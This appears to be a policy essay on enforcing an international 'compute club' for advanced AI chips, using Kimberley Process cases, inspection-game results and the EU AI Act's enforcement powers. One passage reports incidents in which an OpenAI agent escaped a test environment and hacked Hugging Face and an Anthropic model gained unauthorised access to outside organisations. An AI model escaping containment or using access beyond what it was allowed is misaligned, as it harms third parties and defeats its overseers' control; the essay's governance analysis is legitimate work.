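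A club cannot set its decision rate just by writing a rule. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Roberts (2001) observed that members of a large treaty may not feel threatened by a distant violator. Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's. Iklé wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", but Roberts found that many allies distrusted American evidence. Some probably also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

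Members also act more readily when they have little to lose. The Kimberley Process excluded the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic, whose exports hardly mattered to the other members. A compute club might likewise act on 90% of findings against a small member but 20% of findings against one whose companies design the chips or rent out much of the world's computing. The threat of exclusion would then be weakest against the governments best able to train a dangerous model.

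The chance of detection would also vary, especially with the size of what a government is hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, counts 20.2 million advanced chips produced, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It estimates that they could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. It judges that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can completely rule one out. A government with a much smaller project could reasonably expect a detection rate well below 45%.

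### A minimum design

The two tests and the Kimberley cases together suggest six things that a club would need before members or cheats could take exclusion seriously.

| Element | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|
| Data the host does not control | Ghana derived its production figures from its exports, so the two always matched |
| Inspection on demand, within a deadline | Venezuela received a team almost two years after members called for an urgent mission, then decided where it went |
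| Published findings | The 2009 report on Zimbabwe was confidential, and dealers had no official warning about Marange stones |
| A vote that the accused and its allies cannot block | Zimbabwe admitted breaking the rules and avoided suspension |
| Graded penalties | Ghana accepted outside inspection of its exports, which kept legal miners in business |
| A route back, with conditions | The Republic of Congo had to commission a geological survey; the Central African Republic's last restrictions ended before officials could work in all its diamond fields |

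For chips, the independent data would come mainly from makers' sales records, which a club could back up with location checks and sampling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give governments 120 days to find their large chip clusters, list them and move them to declared sites that inspectors can enter. A trading club would not need all of that at first, but an inventory with a deadline would give later inspections a starting point.

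Inspections on demand should supplement random ones. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits in advance to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while any visits remain, but has no reason to once it knows that none are left. A Kimberley Process member that has just hosted a review is in a similar position, since it can expect several years without another. A club should therefore keep some visits in reserve and never tell a member that no more are coming.

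A percentage threshold gives less protection against blocking in a small club than in a large one. If a club of eight barred the accused member from voting and required 75% of the other seven, it would need six votes, so two allies could block a decision. A two-thirds rule would require five votes, so blocking it would take three allies. Founders who expect members to vote in blocs should calculate how many allies could block a decision in their own club before choosing a threshold.

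For violations that anyone can verify, the club could avoid the problem by making exclusion the default when members disagree. If a government hasn't admitted inspectors by the deadline, new chip deliveries could stop automatically until members vote to restart them. The Kimberley Process used a similar default for mining zones in the Central African Republic. The automatic rule should cover only plain facts such as a missed deadline, because otherwise a hostile minority could keep an innocent member out.

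Graded penalties can deter more than full exclusion if members are readier to use them. Suppose a partial penalty causes a violator half the loss that exclusion would, and members would impose it in 90% of confirmed cases but impose exclusion in only 20%. The expected loss after a confirmed violation is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the loss from exclusion, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if exclusion is the only penalty. The club could start with outside inspection of all chip imports and a limit on new deliveries, and exclude only members that still refuse to comply.

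Letting excluded members return reduces the harm of a mistaken exclusion, so members also need less certainty before they act. If the chance of a quick return cut the harm of wrongful exclusion from four times the benefit of rightful exclusion to twice, members would need to be 67% sure instead of 80%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would likewise let states reconsider their measures once a country complies. But the club has to publish the conditions for return and check that they are met. When Venezuela broke the terms of its self-suspension from the Kimberley Process, members simply extended the suspension.

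### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act already links inspection to exclusion from a market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission supervises companies, not governments, so the arrangement is far from a compute club, but it includes several things that the Kimberley Process lacks.

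The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It must first consult a board of member states, but doesn't need the company's consent.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may see as much as the company's own employees, and the Commission sets the deadline. It can order the company to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. Before appointing outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the past 12 months.

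*Article 93* then lets the Commission ask a company to fix its breaches, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give access or take a requested measure. The company must have a chance to respond before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

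A company under investigation by the European Commission has no vote in the case. This is probably the biggest difference from the Kimberley Process, but also the hardest to copy, because the European Union's member states had already agreed to let the Commission enforce common rules. Governments in a compute club would have to give a new body power over themselves.

The Commission has so far moved cautiously. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal talks with companies a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when those fall short. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesperson said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases",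 according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Two incidents from the summer gave the AI Office a hard first case. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

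OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, so about five months had passed without a formal investigation. Part of the delay is understandable, since the Commission's powers began only in August and it is unclear whether the act's research exemption covers tests like these. Some lawyers argue that it does. A compute club could face the same dispute over whether a secret training run counts as research, so its founders should settle the question in the text of its agreement.

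Staffing is another limit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before the powers took effect, with just over 40 in its safety unit. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also still depends heavily on what companies report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing use.

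Christoph expects companies to judge the law by its first cases. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms, its investigations produced no fines in the first year, but platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw proceedings open. Members of a compute club would probably be just as unsure at first how often it would decide to act on violations, so letting an early, well-documented violation pass could weaken the threat of exclusion for years.

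Withdrawing a model from the European market also puts little pressure on a company that uses the model only internally. Venezuela faced a similarly weak threat when members said they would close official export channels that it had stopped using. The Commission can still fine such a company, because the fine depends on its total turnover. A compute club would likewise need some leverage over members that already have all the chips they want.

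### Secrecy, membership and speed

Inspectors could steal model weights or reveal the location of sensitive sites, and governments will object on those grounds. But a club can publish a finding without publishing all the evidence behind it. In proceedings over fines, the Commission can require a company to mark its business secrets, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. Named outside lawyers and experts may read the full file under strict terms. A club could similarly publish the inspectors' conclusion, how confident they are in it and a description of what the host withheld.

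Some hosts would still refuse inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often replace technical tools that aren't ready yet, but this means asking for more intrusive visits just when trust is lowest. A club could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, but not proof. Suppose 60% of flagged violators would refuse, as would 20% of flagged but innocent members, because they have secrets to protect. A refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 36% to about 63%. That is below the 80% bar for exclusion but could justify a smaller penalty, such as a limit on new chips.

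Strict terms could also keep important countries out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements between two AI rivals, finds a minimum intensity of monitoring below which cheating pays and a maximum above which a country would rather not join. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, which isn't guaranteed. If the minimum is higher, weakening inspection to attract members produces a larger club that can't deter cheating.

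The Kimberley Process's record is a reason to start a compute club with few members and strong rules, because members that join under a consensus rule can veto stricter terms later. Chip production is concentrated enough that a few governments could offer members valuable access to advanced chips from the start. Exclusion would stop working if rival chipmakers outside the club caught up, because an excluded country could buy from them.

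The most serious objection is that monitoring may be too slow. Even Smillie's challenge missions could have taken nearly three months to produce a report, so a training run of that length might be almost over before members voted. Excluding the government afterwards might deter the next one, but the model would still exist.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows that deterring cheating can take much less monitoring than preventing it. In its starting case, a secret programme needs 12 months to succeed. Monitoring that would detect it at an average rate of 0.032 a month, or about once in 31 months, is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, six times as high. If the programme needed only three months and nothing else changed, both rates would have to quadruple.

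A club therefore needs a way to act before it is sure. In urgent cases, the Commission has the formal power to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. If a short, reversible pause does only half as much harm to an innocent member as it does good against a violator, the bar for imposing one is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%, and the alarm's 36% is just above it.

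Stopping chip deliveries for a few weeks wouldn't interrupt a training run on chips a country already has. The pause would have to cover the suspicious computing work itself, with inspectors on site to check that it had stopped. Members would need to accept this rule when they join, because a government in the middle of a secret training run is unlikely to agree to it.
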